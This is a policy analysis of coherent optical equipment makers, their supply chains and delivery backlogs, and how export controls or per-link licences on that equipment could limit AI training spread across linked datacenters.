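# Coherent optical equipment vendors as a control point for links between AI datacenters

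## Coherent optical links between AI sites

Telecom carriers and cloud companies use coherent optical equipment to send large amounts of data through fiber over tens to thousands of kilometers. Each end of a link has a coherent transceiver, a module that encodes data in the amplitude, phase and polarization of laser light and recovers it by mixing the arriving signal with light from a second laser. The line system between the ends consists of amplifiers, filters and switches that let one fiber carry many wavelengths of light, each with its own stream of data. A few companies make most of this equipment.

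Cloud companies now buy coherent optical equipment to connect separate datacenters closely enough for their chips to train one AI model together. Anyone who hopes to limit AI training by law or treaty therefore has reason to consider the links as well as the chips, and to ask whether the equipment's makers could help enforce a limit.

If a rule capped the computing power of any one datacenter, an operator who wanted more could build two sites, each just under the cap, and run fiber between them. If the link carried enough data with little enough delay, the two sites could train a model that neither could train alone, and both would still comply. The rule could instead cap the combined computing power of all the sites that work on one model, but then an inspector would have to find out which sites those are. The inspector could learn what a building is connected to from the fiber and the equipment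 on it, but not from the chips inside.

### Why companies join sites

Companies already link datacenters for reasons unrelated to caps on computing. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that construction times, permits and electricity supply had brought single-site training close to its limit. Google had by then trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several datacenters. It was also expanding three sites about 24 km apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, with a fourth about 80 km away in Lincoln, and the analysts expected the four together to draw about a gigawatt by 2026.

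The industry now calls this practice "scale across". Gareau (2026), in *Optics In and Around the Data Center*, a talk by an engineer at the equipment maker Ciena, described it as a new application that exists because of power constraints. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* (2026) likewise says that power, cooling and space at a site limit the size of a cluster, rather than the supply of chips. Both companies sell networking gear, so they have an interest in saying this. Google's building program is better evidence because Google was spending its own money.

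Training places heavy demands on a network. In the usual method, as Patel and colleagues explain, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. At the end of every step, all the groups must exchange and average their proposed adjustments to the model before any can continue, so the data moves in bursts while the chips wait. Distance adds a delay that no equipment can remove. Light in fiber travels only about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip between the US coasts takes at least 43 milliseconds. Operators can respond by synchronizing distant sites less often, but how much capacity a training run then needs is disputed.

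### From one switch to another

When data from a chip in one datacenter reaches a switch at the edge of the building's network, the switch passes it as an electrical signal to a coherent transceiver. The transceiver's coherent digital signal processor (DSP) packs the data into a new frame and adds error-correcting code, extra bits that the DSP at the far end uses to reconstruct data damaged in transit.

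Next the DSP groups the bits into symbols, each a state of the light wave. In 16QAM, a common format, the wave can take 16 combinations of amplitude and phase, enough to represent four bits. Light's two polarizations can carry separate signals, so each symbol period delivers eight bits. A rate of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) therefore takes 100 billion symbols per second, and somewhat more with the error-correcting code. Nokia's *Coherent Digital Signal Processors* lists an 800 Gb/s chip, made on a 3-nanometer process, that can run at up to 135 billion symbols per second.

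Converters on the DSP turn the symbols into voltages, which drive a modulator that imprints them on the light of a tunable laser. Technicians set each laser on the fiber to a different wavelength, and a multiplexer merges the beams, like a prism in reverse. One widely used standard, the industry forum OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024), provides for 32 channels spaced 150 gigahertz apart. At 800 Gb/s each, they carry 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction over a pair of fibers. More elaborate systems roughly double the number of channels by also using the L band, a range of longer wavelengths next to the usual C band.

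Light traveling through fiber loses about 0.25 decibels per kilometer at the wavelengths that coherent systems use, according to slides presented in 2022 to a task force of the standards body IEEE. After 80 km the loss is 20 decibels, which leaves one percent of the light. Amplifiers along the route boost every wavelength at once without converting the light to an electrical signal, so an operator can later upgrade the transceivers at the ends and leave the amplifiers in place. Patel and colleagues give the usual spacing as 60 to 100 km, with a device after every third amplifier to even out the power across wavelengths. At stops along the route, an optical switch can drop some wavelengths and let the rest pass.

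On routes of several thousand kilometers, noise and distortion can build up until the signal needs regenerating, which requires another set of transceivers partway along the route. The distance a signal can travel without regeneration keeps increasing. Converge Digest reports that the US carrier Lumen used Ciena equipment to send a 1.2 Tb/s wavelength over 3,050 km without regeneration.

At the far end, a demultiplexer separates the wavelengths and sends each to its own receiver. The receiver mixes the faint incoming light with light from a local laser of nearly the same wavelength. The interference reveals the signal's phase as well as its strength, in both polarizations. Detectors turn the result into current, converters turn the current into numbers, and the DSP separates the polarizations, removes the distortion and corrects the remaining errors. The bit then leaves through an ordinary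 port on the second switch.

### Why distance calls for coherent detection

Most optical modules in an AI datacenter are direct-detect transceivers, which are much simpler than coherent ones. They encode data only in the brightness of the light, typically using four levels to represent two bits at a time, and the receiver only has to measure that brightness. They don't need a second laser to mix with the incoming light, or a tunable laser. Much of the news about "optical transceivers" for AI, and many of the market figures, concern these modules.

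They fail over long distances mainly because of dispersion. A modulated beam always contains a range of wavelengths, which travel through glass at slightly different speeds. At the wavelengths coherent systems use, standard fiber spreads a signal by about 17 picoseconds per kilometer for each nanometer of its spectral width. A signal of 100 billion symbols per second is about 0.8 nanometers wide, so after 80 km each symbol has spread from 10 picoseconds to more than 1,000 and overlaps roughly a hundred of its neighbors.

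A coherent receiver can undo this. It records phase as well as amplitude, so the DSP can reconstruct the original signal with "virtually no penalty", according to the IEEE slides. A direct-detect receiver does not record phase. Its designers avoid the problem by working near 1,310 nanometers, where fiber spreads light least, but the loss at that wavelength rises to 0.43 decibels per kilometer. Less than a two-thousandth of the light remains after 80 km, and a line system's standard amplifiers do not work at that wavelength. Even short links have become difficult as speeds rise. Slides from a 2024 workshop at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describe a second layer of error correction for direct-detect modules to cope with dispersion at 2 and 10 km.

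Coherent optics are therefore moving into shorter links. In the slides, Gareau expects direct-detect to keep dominating below 500 meters and recommends coherent modules for training over distance. For distances in between, Maniloff (2024), in *IEEE P802.3dj Coherent PHYs*, reported that the IEEE group writing the next Ethernet standards was using coherent methods for its 10, 20 and 40 km targets. The OIF has issued a coherent standard for unamplified links of up to 10 km.

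A rule that singles out coherent equipment would not affect buildings a few hundred meters apart on one campus, however large the campus, because they can share a training run over direct-detect modules. As coherent modules spread to links of a few kilometers, buying them will be weaker evidence that the buyer is joining distant sites. The IEEE slides put the area of an 800 Gb/s coherent DSP at only 1.15 times that of a comparable direct-detect one, so the coherent chip is not an exotic part either.

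### Transponders and pluggable modules

Coherent transceivers come in two physical forms. The older is the transponder, a unit that sits in its own shelf between the datacenter's switches and the line system. It connects to the switches through ordinary short-range ports and sends a coherent signal into the fiber. Transponders carry the most data per fiber over the longest distances. They also use more power than the newer form, and each vendor's high-performance design is proprietary, so the transponders at both ends of a wavelength normally come from the same company.

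The newer form is a finger-sized pluggable module that goes straight into a port on a switch or router. ZR modules follow a common OIF standard so that modules from different vendors can work together. The 800ZR agreement covers a single amplified span of 80 to 120 km. ZR+ modules reach further, mainly through stronger error correction. Cisco (2025) rates its 800 Gb/s ZR+ module for more than 1,000 km on an amplified line and says that both ZR and ZR+ modules work in other makers' equipment. In September 2026, the OIF published a ZR standard that doubles the speed to 1.6 Tb/s on one wavelength, also for up to 120 km (Semiconductor Today, *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA, doubling capacity per wavelength*, 2026).

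Pluggable modules are taking over work that used to need a transponder. Converge Digest reports that Internet2, the network of American universities and research institutions, has run 400 Gb/s ZR+ modules over more than 1,500 km on open line systems, which accept transceivers from other vendors. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro*, a summary of that research firm's market figures for the third quarter of 2026, describes operators eliminating transponder shelves by plugging ZR and ZR+ modules into routers. It also reports that 400 and 800 Gb/s wavelengths account for the largest volumes.

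Long routes still need a line system after the shelf is removed, but short routes can do without one. Cisco says its 800ZR module can reach up to 75 km without an amplifier, and Patel and colleagues note that an operator with plenty of fiber can give each ZR module its own pair. Most of the cost of a fiber route is in digging the trench, so American cloud companies often lay far more fiber than they need. Where fiber is scarce, as in some cities abroad where they can get only two to four pairs, they have to carry more traffic on each pair, using multiplexers and the rest of the line equipment.

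### Counting the equipment on two links

In *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research*, Deaton (2025) reported that Internet2 engineers had connected two datacenters 300 km apart at 57.6 Tb/s for an unnamed industry member, using one fiber pair with its own line system. This figure is lit capacity, meaning what the installed equipment can carry, whether or not anyone uses it. The plan was to connect five datacenters over more than 3,400 km of routes, with a total capacity of over 138 Tb/s.

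Deaton does not give the rate per wavelength. At 800 Gb/s, the link needs 72 wavelengths and, with a transceiver at each end of every wavelength, 144 transceivers. With amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, it also needs two to four amplifier sites between the ends. The 800 Gb/s rate is a reasonable assumption, though not certain. The later phase was to add 80.8 Tb/s, and both capacities are whole multiples of 800 Gb/s (and of 400), while 80.8 Tb/s is not a multiple of the 1.2 Tb/s that some newer transponders reach. The 72 wavelengths would not fit on the 800ZR channel plan, even with a second band to double its 32 channels. Internet2's engineers would have had to pack them more closely or use wider bands, which is consistent with Deaton's remark that they used the full available spectrum.

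WhiteFiber, which rents out AI computing clusters, has a link with more capacity over a shorter distance. The figures come from the company and its suppliers. *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, which Haim wrote for DriveNets, the maker of the link's switches, reports 136 Tb/s in each direction between two datacenters 83 km apart, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light's travel time through the fiber accounts for about 0.83 milliseconds of that. Haim also reports that training across the two sites ran at close to the speed of training within one, but this result comes from DriveNets' own benchmark and should be checked independently.

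Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the link uses 12 strands of fiber, so its total capacity is not comparable with what Internet2 gets from one pair. If all 12 strands are in service as six pairs, each pair carries about 23 Tb/s, well under half of Internet2's figure. Haim does not name the optics. At 800 Gb/s per wavelength, the link would need 170 wavelengths, or 28 to 29 per pair. That is within the 32 channels of the 800ZR standard, and 83 km is within its range, so ordinary pluggable modules could probably carry this traffic.

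| Rate per wavelength | Internet2, 57.6 Tb/s: wavelengths | Internet2: transceivers | WhiteFiber, 136 Tb/s: wavelengths | WhiteFiber: transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 144 | 288 | 340 | 680 |
| 800 Gb/s | 72 | 144 | 170 | 340 |
| 1.2 Tb/s | 48 | 96 | 114 | 228 |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 36 | 72 | 85 | 170 |

Either link would use well under one percent of a year's supply of 400 Gb/s pluggable modules, since hundreds of thousands ship each year, according to figures from the research firm Cignal AI in Gareau's slides. Each generation of faster transceivers also reduces the number of modules a link needs.

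Because few companies supply coherent optical equipment, some propose that governments block sales to certain buyers or require a license for each sale. Another proposal would allow sales but require the equipment to report what it connects and its capacity. Skeptics expect neither approach to work, because buyers could turn to other suppliers or train AI models across sites with much less capacity between them.

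## How concentrated the supply is

Denial and reporting would both fail if buyers could easily turn to a company that ignored the rule. Both therefore need a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain so concentrated that those who control it can deny others what they need or attach conditions to it. Even with few makers, control is weak if new ones can enter quickly, if buyers can manage with a substitute, or if one of the makers answers to a government that rejects the rule. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, are the usual example of a strong chokepoint. ASML of the Netherlands became their only commercial maker after decades of development, and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China.

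Which governments count as friendly depends on the rule. Huawei and ZTE are the alternative suppliers that weaken a US export control aimed at China, but if China had joined an international agreement, they would be two more companies that could help enforce it.

Market shares also measure only last year's sales, so they don't show who could supply equipment if the leaders withdrew. A company with a small share may depend on a leader for its most important chip.

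### Complete systems

The broadest figures cover optical transport, which includes nearly all the equipment that carriers and cloud companies use to send data over distance. Sales were $16 billion in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro in Signal Integrity Journal. Huawei had the largest share of systems revenue that year, followed by Ciena, Nokia, ZTE and Cisco. The first four of these together had over 80 percent of systems revenue in the four quarters to March 2026, Signal Integrity Journal reported in May.

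Two of those four are Chinese, so supply at this level is concentrated, but only partly among companies from the US and its allies. In datacenter interconnect alone, Ciena, Nokia and Cisco led in 2025, and much of the revenue came from North America. US rules keep Huawei and ZTE out of American networks, so they were not competing for the biggest customers. The ranking is therefore a good guide to who equips American cloud companies, but not to which vendors a developer in China, the Gulf or Southeast Asia would use, since Huawei sells in all three. Western vendors have the strongest hold on the market in the United States, where the government could regulate the datacenters directly.

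Most optical transport equipment goes to buyers who have nothing to do with AI training. Dell'Oro Group's *Optical transport equipment market up 15% year on year in 2Q 2026* put cloud providers' share of revenue at 34 percent for that quarter. A license requirement on every sale would fall mainly on phone and internet carriers. Exempting the carriers would leave a gap, because some of them build and run private fiber networks for cloud companies. On Ciena's September 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, Gary Smith, said that smaller AI cloud companies were getting networks through such deals, and that about half of Ciena's business now comes directly from the largest cloud companies (Statementdog transcript, *Ciena Corporation (CIEN) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). For the rest of Ciena's business, the buyer named on the order may not be the company whose datacenters the link will join.

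Several smaller makers outside the top four also sell complete systems. 1Finity, Adtran, Cisco and Smartoptics all gained share in the first nine months of 2025, according to Signal Integrity Journal. Some smaller makers may depend on a competitor's parts, however. The research firm Cignal AI noted in April 2026 that Smartoptics and PacketLight, an Israeli maker, may be using other companies' pluggable modules based on chips from Acacia, which Cisco owns. If Cisco had to stop supplying a class of end users, it could make its own customers do the same. Cignal AI expects these smaller makers to buy from several module suppliers as more become available, which would reduce Cisco's leverage.

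### Open line systems

Supply is most concentrated in open line systems, which operators buy separately from the transceivers. Ciena and Nokia held over 85 percent of this market in the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's account of Dell'Oro's figures. That share is secondhand, and *Best RAN growth in five years, but 5G outlook remains flat* (Blackman, 2026) does not confirm it, though it matches the blog's figure of 24 percent growth for the whole optical transport market in that quarter. Dell'Oro Group provides better support, having named Ciena and Nokia as the leaders in open line systems a quarter earlier, as does Smith, who claimed roughly 70 percent for Ciena alone. If he meant current sales, Nokia has roughly 15 percent or more, and all other makers share less than 15 percent.

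Ciena's lead is smaller when transceivers are counted. Dell'Oro Group's *IPoDWDM Market Forecast to Grow at 27 Percent CAGR* (2026) put Ciena's share at about 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 for a category that combines open line systems, pluggable modules and separately sold transponders. Ciena expects its share of all optical systems and pluggable modules to be about 30 percent in its fiscal year 2026.

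Two companies, one American and one Finnish, have an 85 percent share of open line systems, but that figure overstates their strength as a chokepoint because it leaves out line systems that vendors sell as a package with their own transponders. Huawei, ZTE and others make those packages, and a buyer who could not get an open line system could use one instead. Line systems rely on a type of optical amplifier that has been on the market since the 1990s and that Chinese component makers also sell. Smith attributes Ciena's position to having been first to market, an advantage that matters less once buyers can't get their first choice. Short routes may not need amplifiers.

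A control on line systems would also come too late for routes that already have them, because operators can keep upgrading the transceivers at the ends.

For new long routes, Ciena has designed its next line system, Hyper-Rail, with the largest cloud companies. It fits much more amplifier capacity into the same space, and Smith said its purpose is to spread AI training across datacenters over greater distances. Ciena expects large shipments during 2027. If customers buy Hyper-Rail mainly for such training, a regulator could learn more about a buyer's plans from an order for it than from an order for transceivers, which have many ordinary uses.

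### Pluggable modules and DSPs

Two American companies shipped the most ZR and ZR+ modules in the first quarter of 2026. Cisco's Acacia came first and Marvell second, according to Dell'Oro Group.

Many companies can assemble a module, but far fewer can design the coherent DSP inside it. Marvell sells complete modules and also supplies DSPs to other module makers, so counting brands overstates the number of independent sources.

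DSPs for long routes have traditionally come from equipment makers that design their own. Cignal AI lists Ciena, Huawei, Infinera and Nokia as the companies that did best when coherent optics were used mainly on these routes. Pluggable modules let companies that sold no line systems enter the market, and Acacia and Marvell dominated DSPs at 400 Gb/s. Ciena and Nokia are trying to take share from them at 800 Gb/s. Cisco, Ciena and Nokia will divide the early orders from Meta, one of the largest buyers. At least four Western companies therefore supply DSPs for 800 Gb/s pluggables, compared with the two that dominated the previous generation.

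Marvell missed those early orders because its first 800 Gb/s DSP lacked the standard version of probabilistic constellation shaping, a technique that sends low-power symbols more often than high-power ones so that a signal tolerates more noise. Marvell has to revise the chip, and Cignal AI is unsure whether the company will catch up in later years, even though it was one of the two leaders and already had customers and engineers. A company starting from nothing would need a design team, access to an advanced chip process and a major buyer willing to test its product, so new DSP makers could not replace a withdrawn supplier within a year or two. Existing makers with a working chip could expand much sooner if their own suppliers kept up.

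Buyers have even fewer choices at the top of the performance range. Ciena says its WaveLogic 6 Extreme was still the only high-performance 1.6 Tb/s transceiver on the market 18 months after its release. Cignal AI expects DSPs for the longest distances to stay in-house at companies that also build the systems. But few AI operators need Ciena's chip. A buyer without it can use more wavelengths at 800 Gb/s, though this takes more power, space and fiber. Cignal AI also expects DSPs for 1.6 Tb/s ZR+ modules, due in 2027 or 2028, to handle all but the most demanding routes.

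Ciena also has two arrangements to supply its technology to large cloud companies that build their own equipment. One covers a complete module, including the DSP and surrounding electronics, for use across the customer's global network. In both cases, the cloud company has replaced the system vendor but still depends on the DSP maker. A rule that applied only to makers of finished systems would not cover these arrangements.

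The DSP is the more promising layer for a control, since every coherent transceiver needs one and few companies design them, but the number of units makes a control difficult. Cignal AI forecasts shipments of more than 200,000 modules of the 800 Gb/s ZR family in 2026. One percent of those, or 2,000 modules, would light 13 links, each with the 57.6 Tb/s capacity of Internet2's link. DSP makers could therefore cut off large, regular supply to a country and still fail to stop a single pair of datacenters from getting the modules it needs.

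### Lasers, modulators and chip fabrication

Established suppliers of the lasers, modulators and detectors in coherent transceivers include Lumentum and Coherent Corp. in the United States and Sumitomo Electric and Furukawa Electric in Japan. Some transceiver makers, including Nokia, also make their own. Unlike in open line systems, no one or two companies dominate the supply of these parts, and most of the established suppliers are in allied countries.

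Designers can make modulators from indium phosphide, silicon or lithium niobate, and detectors from indium phosphide or silicon. The laser still needs indium phosphide or a similar compound, because silicon emits light very poorly. Suppliers of indium phosphide, of which China is a prominent one, therefore have some leverage of their own.

Current shortages show how hard it is to expand this layer. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* described a severe shortage of indium phosphide laser chips in August 2026, with demand for high-speed datacenter optics about 30 percent above supply. That estimate mostly covers direct-detect modules, but coherent lasers use the same material and similar factories, so the two kinds of module compete for some of the same capacity.

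Chip fabrication has the fewest companies of any layer. Nokia's 800 Gb/s DSP uses a 3-nanometer process, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produce chips of that class in volume. TSMC, in Taiwan, is by far the largest of the three and probably makes most of the Western DSPs. A new foundry would cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. Older processes are a partial substitute. Coherent DSPs that run at 400 Gb/s generally use 7-nanometer processes, and an operator can match the total capacity of 800 Gb/s links by using twice as many wavelengths.

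A foundry could enforce a rule against a particular chip designer, but it would have trouble enforcing one against a particular link, because it delivers wafers to Marvell or Cisco without knowing which modules or datacenters the chips will go into. The maker of a complete system often knows which link its equipment serves, because it surveys the route, configures the line system and services it afterward, but its customers have more alternative suppliers. Licensing by end user would therefore have to involve the system and module makers, even though the foundries are harder to replace.

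### Which governments have authority

The home governments of the main companies are easy to list, but a state can also control exports from factories on its territory, whoever owns them.

| Company | Home | Main role | Other places that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciena | United States | Systems, line systems, modules and their DSPs | Canada, for much of its engineering |
| Cisco, including Acacia | United States | Systems, modules and their DSPs | |
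| Marvell | United States | Modules and DSPs | |
| Nokia, including Infinera | Finland | Systems, line systems, modules and their DSPs | United States, for indium phosphide chips |
| Adtran | United States | Systems | Germany |
| Smartoptics | Norway | Systems | |
| 1Finity, part of Fujitsu | Japan | Systems | |
| NEC | Japan | Systems, including undersea cables | |
| NTT Innovative Devices | Japan | DSPs and optical components | |
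| Lumentum | United States | Lasers and other components | Japan and the United Kingdom, for laser chips |
| Coherent Corp. | United States | Lasers, other components and modules | Sweden, for laser chips |
| Sumitomo Electric, Furukawa Electric | Japan | Lasers and other components | |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Chip fabrication | |
| Huawei | China | Systems and their DSPs | |
| ZTE | China | Systems | |

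Nokia bought the California company Infinera for $2.3 billion in February 2025, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reports. The deal merged two of the four companies that had led in long-distance coherent optics with their own DSPs, leaving Ciena, Nokia and Huawei. It also gave Nokia, a Finnish company, an indium phosphide plant in the United States. The US government can license exports from that plant, while Finland licenses what Nokia ships from Finnish territory under the European Union's export rules. Controlling all of Nokia's products would be much easier if both governments cooperated.

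Japan's share of system sales understates its importance. Fujitsu and NEC can build complete systems, NTT designs coherent DSPs, and Japanese firms make many of the lasers. If the United States and Finland restricted sales and Japan did not, a buyer could still get everything needed for a link from companies based in Japan. Some of the parts might contain US technology, however, and so could fall under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. Using the rule against an unwilling ally would be politically damaging.

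A workable denial regime would therefore need at least the United States, Finland and Japan, plus Taiwan for the chips. It would also have to cover assembly in third countries such as Thailand, where Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that builds optical products for several Western companies, has its main plants. These governments could plausibly coordinate, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already restricted chipmaking equipment together. The coalition would still have no authority over Huawei or ZTE, which have long sold complete systems, and Huawei has its own DSP designs. Whether the two are a real alternative at current speeds depends on how far they can manage without foreign foundries and parts.

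### Delivery dates into 2028

Western makers cannot produce enough for their existing customers. By the third quarter of 2026, some equipment vendors were quoting delivery dates into 2028, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. The blog quotes Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro as saying that cloud providers' spending would have grown by more than 100 percent if supply had been available. Reported growth among large North American cloud providers was 75 percent.

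Ciena's backlog of unfilled orders reached $8.5 billion at the end of its third fiscal quarter, and the company expected it to exceed $10 billion by the end of the fiscal year. The larger figure equals over 14 months of sales at the $8.3 to $8.4 billion that Ciena forecasts as a minimum for fiscal 2027. Customers had asked to receive the vast majority of the backlog during 2027, but Smith said Ciena could not deliver it all by then. Its finance chief, Marc Graff, did not expect supply and demand to balance before 2028. Sellers have reason to talk up demand to investors, but customers are accepting higher prices. Fierce Network's *Ciena’s biggest problem is keeping up with the demand* reported increases ranging from high single-digit percentages to the low 20s, and Graff said some would apply to orders already in the backlog.

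Under these conditions, denying a buyer equipment would take effect quickly. A buyer who lost a 2027 delivery from Ciena would probably face another long wait at a different supplier. Large stockpiles also seem unlikely, since Smith said customers install the equipment and put traffic on it as soon as Ciena can ship it. Denial would affect links still to be built, while operators could keep using equipment already in service.

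The shortage may be less severe at the Chinese makers. Dell'Oro Group found that Chinese optical transport sales fell steeply in the second quarter of 2026 as the country moved spending from telecom networks to computing. Huawei and ZTE could therefore have spare assembly capacity, though they may face component shortages of their own. If they do have spare capacity, a buyer whom the Western makers turned away might get a Chinese system sooner than a permitted buyer could get one from Ciena.

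A shortage also reduces what a vendor loses by complying with a restriction. Refusing a customer normally means losing the sale, but with a year's worth of orders waiting, Ciena could send the same equipment to the next customer in line and lose almost nothing. The shortage gives vendors unusual bargaining power over terms as well. Ciena is already negotiating payment terms and delivery commitments along with prices, and requiring buyers to disclose where the equipment will go would be a modest addition if a government made every vendor do it.

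Large cloud companies would still resist licensing. Two customers each accounted for more than 10 percent of Ciena's quarterly revenue, and customers have recently made commitments to it that run through 2029. Buyers who have planned power, buildings and chips around Ciena's deliveries would lose far more than the price of the optics if a license arrived late. They would press governments for exemptions, and they have the money to finance other suppliers.

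According to an August 2026 report by the research firm LightCounting, cited by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, shortages were pushing cloud companies to work with five to seven suppliers of high-speed optical components instead of two or three. Those figures cover much more than coherent equipment, but Ciena faces the same pressure. Graff said the company was qualifying additional component suppliers and looking for alternative technologies. It has also signed agreements that secure some key components through 2029 and pay for extra capacity to make them.

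Assemblers can add module lines fairly quickly if they can get the chips and lasers, but a new laser plant or DSP takes years. If a restriction were announced now, the market would have little spare capacity to supply excluded buyers, but every one of them would have a reason to fund new laser plants and DSPs. Once those are in production and the backlog shrinks, excluded buyers will have more suppliers to choose from, and vendors will again lose a sale each time they refuse a buyer.

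## The case for export controls and licences

While the shortage lasts, a government that stopped a sale of coherent equipment could delay a link by a year or more, at little cost to the vendor. A control could also affect AI chips that a country already owns and export rules can no longer reach, because the country would need new optical equipment to link chips spread over many sites. Regulators could limit how the chips are combined without recalling them or reading anyone's code. The control would work best alongside a cap on the computing power at each site, because by itself it would not limit a single very large campus.

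### Proposals to limit networking

AI treaty researchers have already suggested limits on networking. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts a datacenter that exceeds an agreed "networking limit" as a possible treaty violation, but does not propose a figure for the limit.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a detailed version. Groups of 128 chips would keep fast connections among themselves, while special networking gear limited each group's traffic with the outside to 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. Inspectors and security cameras would check the gear. The scheme relies on training a model requiring far more communication between groups than using one. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that a group answering users' requests needs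 to move about 85 kilobytes of text per second. To train the model in the usual way, each group must send and receive 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. They think known techniques could cut that about 10,000 times, to 13.1 megabytes per second, and they set their limit roughly 100 times lower than that.

Their limit applies inside datacenters as well as between them. A site with 100,000 chips would normally exchange less than 0.8 Gb/s with the outside, about a thousandth of what one 800 Gb/s wavelength carries. Restricting coherent equipment would be a far looser limit but would need no changes inside datacenters.

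*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar fixed groups of chips and, as an alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses caps that regulators would enforce with audits, cameras and cable inspections. It recommends these caps only alongside measures that track or limit total computing, because progress in distributed training undermines the premise that low bandwidth prevents large training runs.

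These proposals mostly depend on inspectors, datacenter operators and chip designers. Scher and Thiergart also call for monitoring the supply chain for interconnect equipment to prevent tampering with the approved slow cables. No one appears to have proposed acting through the makers of coherent optics, so controlling their sales would extend these ideas.

Controls on coherent optical equipment could take two forms. The United States and its allies could restrict exports to a rival such as China without its consent, leaving their own companies free to build links between datacenters. Or the parties to an agreement on AI training could require a licence for every large link, including those on their own territory.

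### An export control against a rival

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues most US export licenses for civilian goods. It could refuse all applications to export coherent equipment to a country, or consider them case by case. It chose the second approach for some AI chips in January 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the bureau would review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case if applicants met certain security requirements.

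Under a case-by-case policy, a vendor such as Ciena would first classify the equipment and collect a signed end-use statement from the buyer. To judge the risk, BIS would also need the addresses at both ends of the link, the number of wavelengths and the owner of the computers at each end. BIS would share the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle the application or refer it to a higher authority.

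Officials could check the buyer in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues suggest Blue Lantern, the State Department's program for monitoring arms exports, as a model for AI hardware. Its officials make checks before granting a license, before shipment and after delivery.

If BIS approved the sale, the license could name the two sites and cap the number of transceivers. The vendor would declare the license number with each shipment so that customs officials could compare deliveries with the cap. If the vendor installs the system, its engineers could refuse to start up equipment at any other site. They couldn't do this with pluggable modules, which a buyer's own technicians can insert.

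Inspection after delivery is the weakest step, because US officials need the host government's cooperation to visit a site. Under a policy adopted in 2022, BIS can impose further restrictions on a company if its government prevents a check for 60 days, but that only affects later sales. A rival trying to build a large training network would have little reason to admit inspectors. If US officials refused every sale, they would not have to rely on visits, but they would still have to look for equipment diverted through other countries.

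### A license for every large link

An agreement could make inspection a condition of membership. It would also have to cover sales that export law does not, such as Ciena selling equipment to a company that is linking two datacenters in Ohio. Covering those sales would probably take a new statute in the United States.

The closest precedent applies to undersea cables. On June 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a license for owners and operators of submarine line terminal equipment, which converts a cable's optical signals to electrical ones and back. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, based on the draft, that companies leasing fiber in a cable increasingly install their own terminals, and that the FCC considers whoever controls the terminal to control the traffic and so operate the cable. The license therefore covers datacenter operators that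 the FCC did not otherwise regulate, even when their terminals are far inland.

Most owners receive the license automatically. Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) lists the conditions, which include annual reports on circuit capacity and a plan for cyber and physical security. The FCC can revoke the license after notice and a hearing. Companies controlled by a foreign adversary, a US legal category that includes China, do not qualify automatically for new terminals. Neither do companies on the Covered List, the FCC's list of communications equipment and services it considers a security risk.

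This is a precedent for licensing the equipment at the end of a fiber, but the FCC's license neither caps capacity nor considers how many AI chips are at the site. A license under an AI agreement would have to do both, and would need its own procedure:

1. The operator would apply before ordering. It would declare the two sites, the chips at each, the fiber route and the capacity it wanted.
2. A national authority would add up the computing power that the link would join. If site A already had a link to B, and B wanted one to C, the authority would have to count all three.
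3. The license would name the sites and set a maximum lit capacity. Vendors could ship only against a valid license, and would record the serial numbers of the transceivers they delivered.
4. The installer would confirm which serial numbers were in use at each end. Adding wavelengths later would require an amended license.
5. Inspectors from the authority or an international body would visit both sites, compare the transceivers with the records and look for undeclared fibers leaving the buildings.

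Inspectors visiting a datacenter could easily count the transceivers on a link. Internet2's 57.6 Tb/s link, for example, has 72 transceivers at each end, at 800 Gb/s per wavelength. Tracing every other fiber that leaves a large datacenter would take longer, and inspectors might need the carrier's records.

The FCC's experience suggests that such a system would start slowly. In 2025, the FCC had to order cable licensees to report how many entities owned or operated terminals on their systems. Its line-terminal rules began to take effect on September 25, 2026, but the FCC (2026) delayed many sections indefinitely. An authority licensing links on land would probably also have to begin with a census, with many more routes to count.

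### Defining the equipment

Either kind of control needs a definition that a vendor can apply to an order. The thresholds below are illustrations.

| Criterion | Possible threshold | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per wavelength | 800 Gb/s or more | Current high-speed ZR and ZR+ modules and transponders | Twice as many 400 Gb/s wavelengths |
| Symbol rate | 100 billion per second or more | Most 800 Gb/s pluggable modules | 400 Gb/s modules, and some 800 Gb/s designs with denser formats |
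| Reach | More than 120 km | ZR+ modules and long-distance transponders | ZR modules |
| Total capacity | 10 Tb/s or more between two sites | Large links, whatever modules they use | Smaller links, and large ones built from separate orders that nobody adds up |
| End use | Joining AI sites above a computing cap | Any equipment that the seller knows is for that purpose | Buyers who hide or later change the purpose |

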